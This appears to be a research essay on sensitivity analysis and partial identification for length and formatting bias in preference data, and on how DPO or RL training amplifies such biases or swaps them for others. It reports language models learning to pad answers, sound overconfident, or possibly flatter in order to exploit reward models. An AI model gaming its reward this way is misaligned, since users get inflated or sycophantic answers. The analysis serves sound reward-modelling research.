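Here $RR_{UD}$ is the largest ratio by which the confounder changes the risk of the outcome, and $RR_{EU}$ is the largest ratio by which it differs between the treated and untreated groups. The E-value is the strength at which the confounder could explain the whole result if the two ratios were equal:

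$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

In their main example, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies who were only breast-fed. The E-value is 7.2, so to explain this difference away, an unmeasured cause such as smoking would need a roughly sevenfold association with both feeding and death. In another example, breastfeeding was associated with a 20% lower risk of childhood leukaemia. The p-value was below 0.001, but the E-value was only 1.8. A very small p-value therefore doesn't imply that only strong confounding could explain a result away.

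For the 200 pairs, the ratio of the win rates is 62.5/37.5, or 1.67, which gives an E-value of about 2.7. At the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, where the longer response wins 56%, the E-value is about 1.8.

The E-value fits paired choices poorly, however. Formula-fed and breast-fed babies have separate risks of death, but one response's win is the other's loss, so the 37.5% simply follows from the 62.5%. It is therefore unclear whether to treat the 1.67 as a ratio of two win rates or as the odds that the longer response wins its pair. For common outcomes, VanderWeele and Ding advise taking the square root of an odds ratio before using the formula, which would give an E-value of 1.9 instead of 2.7.

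The formula also makes no assumption about how common the hidden trait is. This is usually an advantage, but exactly half of the responses are always "the more complete response in its pair". For a trait that half of the responses have, both ratios would have to reach 3 (75% against 25%) to explain the result, which is more than either E-value.

Experience from medicine is also a poor guide to what counts as a large E-value. VanderWeele and Ding note that two- or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical and social research. Such effects may be ordinary in text. In the 1,000 pairs, for example, the accurate response is four times as likely as the other to be longer and three times as likely to win.

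### The robustness value

Many analysts will already have a regression with several measured features, and Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, provide a method for that case. When a regression omits a confounder, the error in the treatment coefficient is the confounder's impact on the outcome multiplied by its imbalance between treated and untreated cases. Both depend on the confounder's units, which are hard to choose for something like clarity. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore rewrite the error in terms of partial $R^2$, the share of the remaining variation that a variable explains once the others are in the regression:

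$$|\text{bias}| = \sqrt{\frac{R^2_{Y\sim Z|D,X}\; R^2_{D\sim Z|X}}{1 - R^2_{D\sim Z|X}}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\mathrm{sd}(Y^{\perp X,D})}{\mathrm{sd}(D^{\perp X})}$$

$Y$ is the outcome, $D$ the treatment, $X$ the measured features and $Z$ the hidden confounder. The last fraction, a ratio of residual standard deviations, converts the result into units of the outcome.

The robustness value is the share at which the confounder would reduce the estimate to zero if it explained equal shares of the treatment and the outcome:

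$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\Big), \qquad f = \frac{|t|}{\sqrt{\mathrm{df}}}$$

Here $t$ is the coefficient's t-value and df is the regression's degrees of freedom, so a reader can calculate it from almost any published regression table.

For the 200 pairs, the analyst picks one response from each pair at random and records as +1 or −1 whether it is the longer one and whether it won. The correlation between the two is 0.25, $f$ is 0.26 and the robustness value is 23%. A confounder strength of 13% would be enough to remove statistical significance at the one-sided 5% level. The completeness trait in the opening example explains 25% of the variation in which response is longer and 20% of the remaining variation in which one wins. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) explains, a confounder that falls short of the robustness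 value on one side can explain away the whole estimate only if it exceeds that value on the other.

Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which hidden traits explain all the remaining variation in the outcome. In the 200 pairs, such traits would need to explain only 6.25% of the variation in which response is longer. The calculation covers several hidden traits acting together and mistakes in how the regression uses the measured features.

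### Comparing a hidden trait with a measured one

A robustness value of 23% is hard to judge on its own. Cinelli and Hazlett suggest comparing the hidden confounder with a measured variable that ought to be at least as important. In their example, a survey from Darfur, people injured in attacks on their villages held more pro-peace attitudes, and the robustness value was 13.9%. A confounder as strong as gender would explain 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, so it could not remove the effect. The comparison is useful because attackers could see little about their victims except gender, and they targeted women for sexual violence.

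Accuracy is the obvious benchmark for how strong an unmeasured cause such as completeness might be. In the 1,000 pairs, the accurate response was longer 80% of the time and would win 69% of the time at equal length. If completeness were as strongly related to length and preference in the 200 matched pairs, the longer response would win 0.8 × 69% + 0.2 × 31%, or about 61% of the time, even if annotators ignored length. Length would then explain only about one percentage point of the observed 62.5%.

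Cinelli and Hazlett show that judging a hidden confounder's possible strength by a measured variable's estimated strength can mislead, because leaving out the confounder distorts that estimate too. They derive a formal bound to use instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) points out that earlier methods can give wrong conclusions when the measured variables are correlated with the hidden one, as accuracy and completeness very probably are. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that there is no inherent reason why the bias from measured variables should indicate the bias from unmeasured ones.

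*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) shows how inconclusive the comparison can be. For one performance outcome, where the observational methods had failed, a measured feature had enough influence to make a hidden feature with equal influence plausible. But the bias also depends on how closely a confounder's influence on the treatment correlates with its influence on the outcome, and for that measured feature the correlation was weak. Similarly, a completeness trait would cause little bias if it lengthened answers mainly on coding questions but won votes mainly on medical ones.

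### Isolated effects of language

No published study appears to have calculated any of these bounds for a reward model or a preference dataset. The nearest application to text comes from the researchers whose method for weighting whole texts appeared earlier. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish two effects of a feature such as humour. The natural effect includes whatever usually accompanies humour, such as optimism. The isolated effect compares humorous and humourless texts with the same distribution of everything else:

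$$\tau^* = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a=1,\,a^c) - Y(a=0,\,a^c)\,\big], \qquad a^c \sim P^*$$

$Y$ is a reader's response, $a$ indicates whether the text has the feature, $a^c$ is the rest of the text, and $P^*$ is the distribution the analyst chooses for $a^c$.

Nobody can adjust for "the rest of the text" in full, so the analyst replaces it with a summary, such as counts of word categories or an embedding. Whatever the summary leaves out acts as an omitted variable. Lin and colleagues use a doubly robust estimate $\tau_s$ based on the summary and bound its error by

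$$|\tau_s - \tau^*| \;\le\; \sigma\,\nu\; C_Y\, C_D$$

The first factor, $\sigma$, is the typical error in predicting the response from the summary. The second, $\nu$, measures how extreme the weights are, and it grows as overlap gets worse. $C_Y$ and $C_D$ are the analyst's assumptions about how much the missing information would improve the outcome predictions and the weights. A more detailed summary usually lowers $\sigma$ but raises $\nu$, because it makes the feature easier to predict. Their robustness value, $|\tau_s|/(\sigma\nu)$, is the product of $C_Y$ and $C_D$ at which the estimate could change sign. It would be 0.26 for the 200 pairs, but this isn't comparable with the 23% on Cinelli and Hazlett's scale.

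They first tested the method on Amazon reviews. A formula based on ten word categories generated each review's number of "helpful" votes, so the true effects were known. They then estimated the effect of one category while giving the method between two and nine of the others. The estimates generally moved towards the truth as they added categories, although those for several features did not improve until after the fifth. In a harder version, the robustness value for internet slang stayed level up to six categories and then fell sharply. The fall was a useful warning in this case, because the estimate began to move away from the truth at the same point.

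Lin and colleagues' real data were Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. The outcome was whether the writer had lost more than 5% of their body weight, and a clinical trial supplied the true difference between the drugs. They compared summaries of the posts based on word categories, embeddings and seven facts that GPT-3.5 had extracted from each post. Two summaries had the highest robustness values, and one of them, based on word categories combined with a language model, also gave the estimate closest to the trial result. The extracted facts gave an estimate that was positive but too small.

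To judge how strong hidden information might be, they removed relevant categories such as exercise and healing from the best summary and measured how much explanatory power it lost. Hidden information of that strength could not have changed the estimate's sign, and neither could a loss as large as the one from masking the drug names, body weights and words such as "gain" in the posts. But the data were noisy enough that the 95% confidence intervals for every summary included zero, so the sign remained uncertain.

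The Reddit test also differs from preference data because the drug is a fact about the writer, while length is a property of the text that affects the reader. Lin and colleagues assume that all the confounding is in the text, which holds when annotators receive texts at random but not when users write their own prompts. Their bound should still suit length and formatting well, since a program can measure both exactly. *Embedding-Bias in Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) derives a similar bound for analysts who adjust for an embedding. The bias depends on what the embedding misses about the feature multiplied by what it misses about the outcome, so an embedding that misses little about either is safe to use.

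### Reporting a range

Partial identification gives every value of the effect that fits the data and the stated assumptions. Suppose 1,000 users see a pair of answers, 600 of them vote, and 390 of those prefer the longer answer. If nothing is known about the other 400, the share of all users who prefer the longer answer could be anywhere from 39% to 79%. If the developer assumes that the share among non-voters is within 10 percentage points of the voters' 65%, the range narrows to between 61% and 69%.

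No method can guarantee an unbiased estimate here without such an assumption or extra information, as *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) acknowledges. Extra measurements can narrow the range of possible values. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) uses a language model's guesses about the missing outcomes to rule out some values. In a partly simulated customer-service experiment, this made the ranges about 89% narrower on average. Such guesses normally have to be unrelated to who votes once the true preference is known. A model judge that favours long answers might violate this condition if users also vote more often on long answers.

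A developer can also report a range when some of the accuracy marks may be wrong. Suppose the regression on the 1,000 pairs gives a length bonus of 0.89, and she knows only that at most 20% of the marks are wrong, with mistakes equally likely in every kind of pair. She can then report a range from 0.59 to 0.89. *Partial Identification with Noisy Covariates* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2022) covers mistakes that don't follow such a simple pattern. The analyst sets a limit on how far the recorded data may be from the truth, and an algorithm searches for the largest and smallest effects possible within that limit. The method works with backdoor adjustment, inverse propensity weighting and double machine learning.

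The same approach is safer when AI models do the fact-checking, because they may share mistakes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) finds that a panel of model raters gives only bounds unless their mistakes are unrelated. These bounds are useful only if the analyst has checked the raters' error rates against outside evidence.

### What a dataset report would contain

Frauen and colleagues list sensitivity analysis and partial identification for preference data as a research opportunity, and say that adapting them to model evaluation is still largely an open problem. Other fields have also been slow to adopt these methods. Cinelli and Hazlett counted 64 papers in leading political science journals in 2017 that tried to identify a causal effect without an experiment, and only four included a formal sensitivity analysis. Companies can apply these methods to their own records, as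 *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) does for Booking.com.

For preference data, a report could be short. Here is one for the 200 pairs:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Win rate of the longer of two responses with the same content |
| Estimate and 95% interval | 62.5% (56% to 69%) |
| Rosenbaum bound at which significance disappears | 1.3 |
| Robustness value for a zero effect | 23% |
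| Robustness value for lost significance | 13% |
| Win rate if a hidden trait were as strong as accuracy and length had no effect | 61% |
| Hidden traits to check | Completeness, clarity |

The last row requires judgement, but language models can help to draft it. Xiang and colleagues asked four of them for possible hidden confounders in published health studies, and all four gave plausible suggestions. The developer could then have experts rate completeness in 100 randomly chosen pairs. That's too few for a precise adjustment, but enough to show roughly how often the more complete response is longer and how often it wins. The report should also give separate results for different kinds of prompt. It should say how many pairs came from each annotator, because the sign test treats the pairs as independent, and 200 votes from five people contain less information than 200 from 200 people.

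### What the bounds leave open

All these bounds describe an average effect on annotators' choices, so they don't limit what a trained model can exploit. Suppose padding raises an answer's win rate by 20 points on legal questions and lowers it by 20 points on recipe questions, and the two types of question are equally common. The average effect is zero, and a sensitivity analysis might show convincingly that it is close to zero. But a reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn both effects, and a language model trained on its scores can learn to pad its legal answers.

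Even if length has no effect on any annotator, a reward model can still score longer answers higher because length is a sign of completeness. The bounds also apply only to the lengths in the data, whereas training can produce answers longer than any the annotators saw.

A partial remedy is to bound the quality of the trained model's choices instead of an average effect. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) learns a rule for assigning treatments while allowing hidden confounders to change the odds of treatment by up to a chosen factor. The rule chooses between two treatments, a far simpler task than writing text. For language models, Frauen and colleagues propose characterising all the reward functions that fit a model's observed behaviour, which could let developers bound the chance of harmful actions in new conditions.

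A developer could try a crude version that adjusts only for length. She would score each answer as it stands, score it again after subtracting the largest bonus her range allows for words beyond a typical answer's length, and train on the lower score. Padding would then not raise the score, even if the true length bonus were at the top of the range. Answers that need to be long would lose some credit, and the language model could still exploit any feature for which nobody had calculated a range.

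## Whether the correction holds when a model is trained against it

A corrected reward can be right on average and still train a language model badly. Errors in opposite directions cancel when an analyst estimates an average effect, but not during training, because the language model shifts towards the answers that the reward model scores highest, and those scores are often too high.

### How training enlarges a small error

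Suppose a correction leaves a bonus of $c$ for padding. In the exact solution to the training objective, the odds of a padded answer, relative to the same answer without padding, grow by a factor of

$$e^{c/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a leftover bonus of 0.3, the padded version would win only 57% of comparisons with the plain one. But at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting for DPO, its odds rise 20-fold.

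The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example, in which padding helps on legal questions and hurts on recipes, with an average effect of zero. If the two effects are +0.3 and −0.3 and the starting model pads 10% of its answers to each kind of question, the fully trained model pads 69% of its legal answers and 0.6% of its recipes. If the two kinds are equally common, padding rises from 10% to 35% of all answers.

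Training usually stops well short of the exact solution, but it can still enlarge a bias considerably. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added a signature to each answer and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured names typical of women and names typical of Black Americans. When two answers were otherwise identical, the annotators chose the one with the favoured name 72% of the time for gender and 67% for race. The starting model used each favoured kind of name about half the time. After DPO, a small Qwen model gave them probabilities of 96% for gender and 99% for race.

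The size of a bias in the labels is a poor predictor of how much training will increase it. In MultiPref, a dataset of real human judgements, clearly longer responses won 73% of the time, and responses with Markdown formatting beat those without it equally often. DPO lengthened the Qwen model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens, but raised the share with Markdown only from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between runs.

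### When one correlate replaces another

Removing the reward for one surface feature can also increase another. Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to length, confident tone and quality. Among the starting model's answers, all three follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With $\beta = 1$, full training raises the average of feature $j$ by

$$\sum_k \rho_{jk}\, w_k$$

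where $w_k$ is the reward's weight on feature $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting model's answers.

A developer removes the weight on length and leaves the other two at 1. In starting model A, longer answers tend to be better (a correlation of 0.4) but sound less confident (−0.5), because they contain more caveats. In starting model B, longer answers tend to be worse (−0.4), and length is unrelated to tone. Tone is unrelated to quality in both models.

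| Starting model | Reward | Change in length | Change in confident tone | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | +0.9 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| A | Length removed | −0.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | Original | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| B | Length removed | −0.4 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

With model A, the correction stops answers from growing longer, but confident tone rises twice as much as it did before the correction, and quality improves less. A check on length alone would miss both problems. Confident tone rises more even though the developer never changed its weight, because the reward for length had been limiting it by favoring long answers, which contained caveats. With model B, the same correction to the same reward model works as intended.

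*Reward Bias Substitution* uses starting models of this kind to prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish these outcomes, even when the true quality of every response is known. The outcome depends on correlations in the starting model's own answers, and these may differ from the correlations in the test set.

The paper also contains the most direct experiment on substitution. It trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, while its accuracy on TriviaQA trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The same training without the penalty left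 confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

It is less clear that a reward for confidence was responsible. Caveats take up words, so a model penalized for length may drop them even if nothing rewards confidence. The researchers also fixed the size of the penalty instead of estimating the bias, and the developers of their reward model had already curated its training data to reduce length bias. The experiment may therefore show the harm from overcorrecting for length. A smaller penalty would fix that, whereas substitution calls for correcting for confidence as well.

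Flattery is another possible substitute. The same researchers examined 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could encourage flattery. In the training experiment, however, flattery didn't change significantly.

Ferrara and colleagues used R-DPO, a version of DPO with a fixed length penalty. At its published strength, the Qwen model's answers shrank to 138 tokens and the share with Markdown rose to 70%, compared with 62% after ordinary DPO. The Markdown figures are adjusted for length, but so few long answers would remain that I wouldn't put much weight on the adjustment. With a quarter of the penalty, answers averaged 311 tokens and the Markdown share was 63%, too close to 62% to count as substituting formatting for length. The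 evidence so far comes mostly from heavy penalties.

A reward model can also shift its reliance to other features while it is learning. If it can't use length, it may give lists more weight, as the fit to the Chatbot Arena votes did when it left length out.

BA-DPO adds a bias term for each feature the developer declares. The term absorbs part of the annotators' preference, so the language model doesn't have to learn it. When Ferrara and colleagues declared both name biases, gender and race, the method removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused. When they declared only gender, the race bias stayed in the trained model, and the method removed only part of the gender bias.

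### What a fair test needs

A test should include pairs in which the usual correlation is absent or reversed, because a shortcut still works on the original data. Suppose a reward model can identify the accurate response in 80% of the 1,000 pairs and errs equally often whichever response is longer. Relying on that ability alone would predict 65% of the labels, while always choosing the longer response would predict 73%.

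Both rules select the accurate response 80% of the time in these pairs. In new pairs where accuracy and length are unrelated, the first rule still selects it 80% of the time, but the second does so only 50% of the time. Removing the shortcut would therefore lower accuracy on the original labels by 8 points and make the reward model more reliable elsewhere. However, a drop in held-out accuracy doesn't prove that a correction worked, because removing useful content would also lower accuracy.

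Standard benchmarks can also contain shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as small true-or-false programs, such as one that checks whether a response exceeds a certain length. They kept the patterns that predicted the label in one part of the data and again in another. They applied this method to the six subsets of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that several studies use to check that a correction has preserved quality.

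In the Focus subset, the strongest patterns mostly linked length and formatting to the rejected response. A reward model that penalises length would gain accuracy on this subset without judging substance any better. In the Safety subset, an apologetic refusal always identified the correct response. Length predicted the label even in the Ties subset, with an odds ratio of 2. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

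Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test whether any reward model uses these patterns. In their main experiments, on a dataset of sentence pairs, one pattern had an odds ratio of 10 but influenced neither of the two classifiers they tested. A pattern in a benchmark is therefore a reason to check a reward model's score, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

The choice of judge matters too. Ferrara and colleagues scored their trained models' answers with a separate reward model. For the larger of their two main models, the reward model's scores followed answer length almost exactly, so a lower score could mean a worse answer or only a shorter one. Human comparisons of answers of equal length would distinguish these two possibilities. For mathematics, another option is to vary an answer's length while keeping it correct, as Fein and colleagues do.

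Ferrara and colleagues added a measure that needs no judge. They compared how well the trained model's implicit score predicted annotators' labels on pairs that differed clearly in length and on pairs that didn't. For the Qwen model, the difference was 13 points after DPO, at most 2 after BA-DPO and −4 after the milder R-DPO. Zero, which they treat as the goal, may be the wrong target, because if longer responses are often more complete, even an unbiased model could predict the labels better when lengths differ.

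Above all, the developer has to examine how the corrected reward affects a language model's answers. One way that takes little compute is to sample several answers to each prompt and keep the highest-scoring one. *Reward Bias Substitution* used this method to retest the local-regression correction of Huang and colleagues on five reward models. Across all AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

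Although the correction passed its own check, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers within individual prompts, where the choice between answers is made. For three of them, the link between score and length was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer answers after the correction. Length-controlled win rates of the selected answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others, and accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one.

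The paper recommends using at least two starting models from different families and tracking length, confidence and flattery together. It reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported information to rule out substitution. For twelve of them, answers reportedly improved after optimisation, but the other features weren't tracked closely enough to show what else had changed.

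### Planted shortcuts under three training methods

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues planted patterns in either 10% or 90% of the training data. They trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, using DPO, supervised fine-tuning (imitating the chosen responses) and KTO (learning from responses marked good or bad without pairing them). They tested the resulting 162 models on broader data than the training sets.

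The table shows average accuracy across the three models for five of the datasets. In each cell, the first figure is for 10% and the second for 90%.

| Task and planted pattern | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct answers contain certain words | 55.1%, 56.7% | 77.5%, 78.1% | 80.2%, 80.7% |
| Mathematics: correct answers lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8%, 64.3% | 78.7%, 77.9% | 80.0%, 75.1% |
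| Questions about a document: correct answers contain a date | 39.9%, 42.3% | 31.1%, 30.2% | 30.4%, 31.7% |
| Questions about a document: evidence comes late in the text | 43.9%, 32.0% | 30.5%, 30.1% | 30.2%, 29.0% |
| Questions about a document: chosen response is always "no answer" | 46.5%, 10.8% | 30.9%, 28.4% | 30.7%, 20.0% |

The planted words and dates are most like the surface features in preference data, and they barely affected accuracy. But accuracy doesn't measure whether a model learned the pattern, because a model could add a needless date to every answer and still answer correctly.

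Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO can be relatively robust in mathematics. A simpler explanation is that these methods changed the models less. Supervised fine-tuning made three passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003. DPO's accuracy on the document questions also stayed near 31% for every dataset with 10% planted patterns, as it would if training had hardly changed the models. With longer DPO training, the models might have learned the shortcuts.

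### What reweighting left behind

Reversed correlations can also show where a bias remains. When Wang and colleagues reweighted training pairs by their estimated influence, the gain on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons varied greatly by subject. Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after reweighting.

| Subject | Easy | Same style | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5%, 65.5% | 73.2%, 74.3% | 29.9%, 65.9% |
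| Mathematics | 88.7%, 77.3% | 60.6%, 58.4% | 21.4%, 35.2% |
| Code | 73.0%, 73.2% | 52.2%, 52.9% | 29.1%, 29.4% |

The bias almost disappeared in chat but didn't change in code, where a language model trained on the corrected scores could still gain reward by writing longer, more formatted answers. The middle column shows that when two code answers had the same style, the reward model chose the correct one only slightly more often than chance. This suggests that the model relied mostly on style when scoring code, and that reweighting the same pairs didn't make it better at judging code.

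The weights also corrected mainly for length. Among pairs of similar length, the weights were almost unrelated to numbered lists, bullets and headings, so a preference for formatting could remain after the correction. This matters because a reward model can learn a strong formatting preference from less than 1% of its training pairs.

Wang and colleagues then trained other reward models using the weights they had computed for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose by 16.0 points for a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 for a larger one, but by only 2.8 for a Llama model. They didn't train a language model against any of these reward models, so it's unknown how much of the remaining bias a language model would exploit.

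### Looking for biases nobody has listed

Tracking a fixed list of features can't reveal when a model has switched to a feature outside the list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest such features. It reads two responses that a reward model has scored and describes behaviours that might explain the difference in score. Another model then adds each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher score falls. Rewriters also tidy the text, which would tend to raise both scores, so requiring one to fall partly guards against mistaking the effect of tidying for the effect of the behaviour.

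The best version's explanations passed this test 48% of the time on the FsfairX reward model, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for a method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes.

From 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious behaviours:

- padding
- polished, technical wording
- repeating the user's details
- mentioning neighbouring topics
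- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

A single measure of confidence could easily miss the last two, because one makes an answer sound more certain and the other less. But the search finds only what a reward model rewards. He and colleagues used a language model to decide which behaviours were unrelated to quality, though a precise statement of uncertainty is sometimes what a user needs.

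The correction consisted of adding the suspicious behaviours to rejected responses and training the reward models on the new pairs. The control, which many debiasing studies lack, was training on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to superficially attractive answers, FsfairX rose from 70.2% to 77.8%. Ordinary data alone raised it to 74.8%, so targeting the biases accounted for less than half of the gain. A Skywork reward model rose from 76.9% to 78.0% with the correction and to 77.6% with ordinary data.

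The results by category give little sign of substitution. Across three reward models and five types of superficial answer, 12 of the 15 scores rose, one stayed the same and two fell, the larger fall being 2.4 points for flattery. This is useful evidence about the reward models, but He and colleagues didn't report training language models against them, which is when an overlooked behaviour would be most likely to spread.

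### Whether people's ratings contain a clean signal

All these corrections assume that the labels contain a quality signal that can be separated from the surface features. Asking people what they value might be one way to obtain that signal. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested how well people's stated values match their ratings. They used the PRISM dataset, in which 1,396 people rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and safety, then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a 100-point scale.

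Chen and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt while adjusting for the model, the answer's position and the other features they measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.6 more points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusal language with 2.1 fewer. The survey had no questions about any of these features.

People's stated priorities barely predicted how much weight they gave to the text features meant to represent those priorities. People who valued safety highly, for example, didn't reliably give more credit to cautionary phrases. But people did give higher ratings to models that *other* participants saw as strong on the qualities they valued. So their priorities were real, but the text measures failed to capture them. An analyst who uses similar measures to adjust for quality will mistake some of the effect of quality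 for an effect of length.

People also differ in how much length affects their ratings. Those who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave it less weight. A single length correction will therefore be too strong for some users and too weak for others, even if it is right on average.

Asking for ratings of factuality instead of overall preference wouldn't solve the problem. Of the 12 features that Chen and colleagues measured, length had the strongest link to how factual people thought their chosen answer was. This link may not be a bias, because the survey item combined "factual" with "informative", and the median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one may well have told people more. A developer can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the link is bias, and needs other evidence, such as answers that experts have checked.
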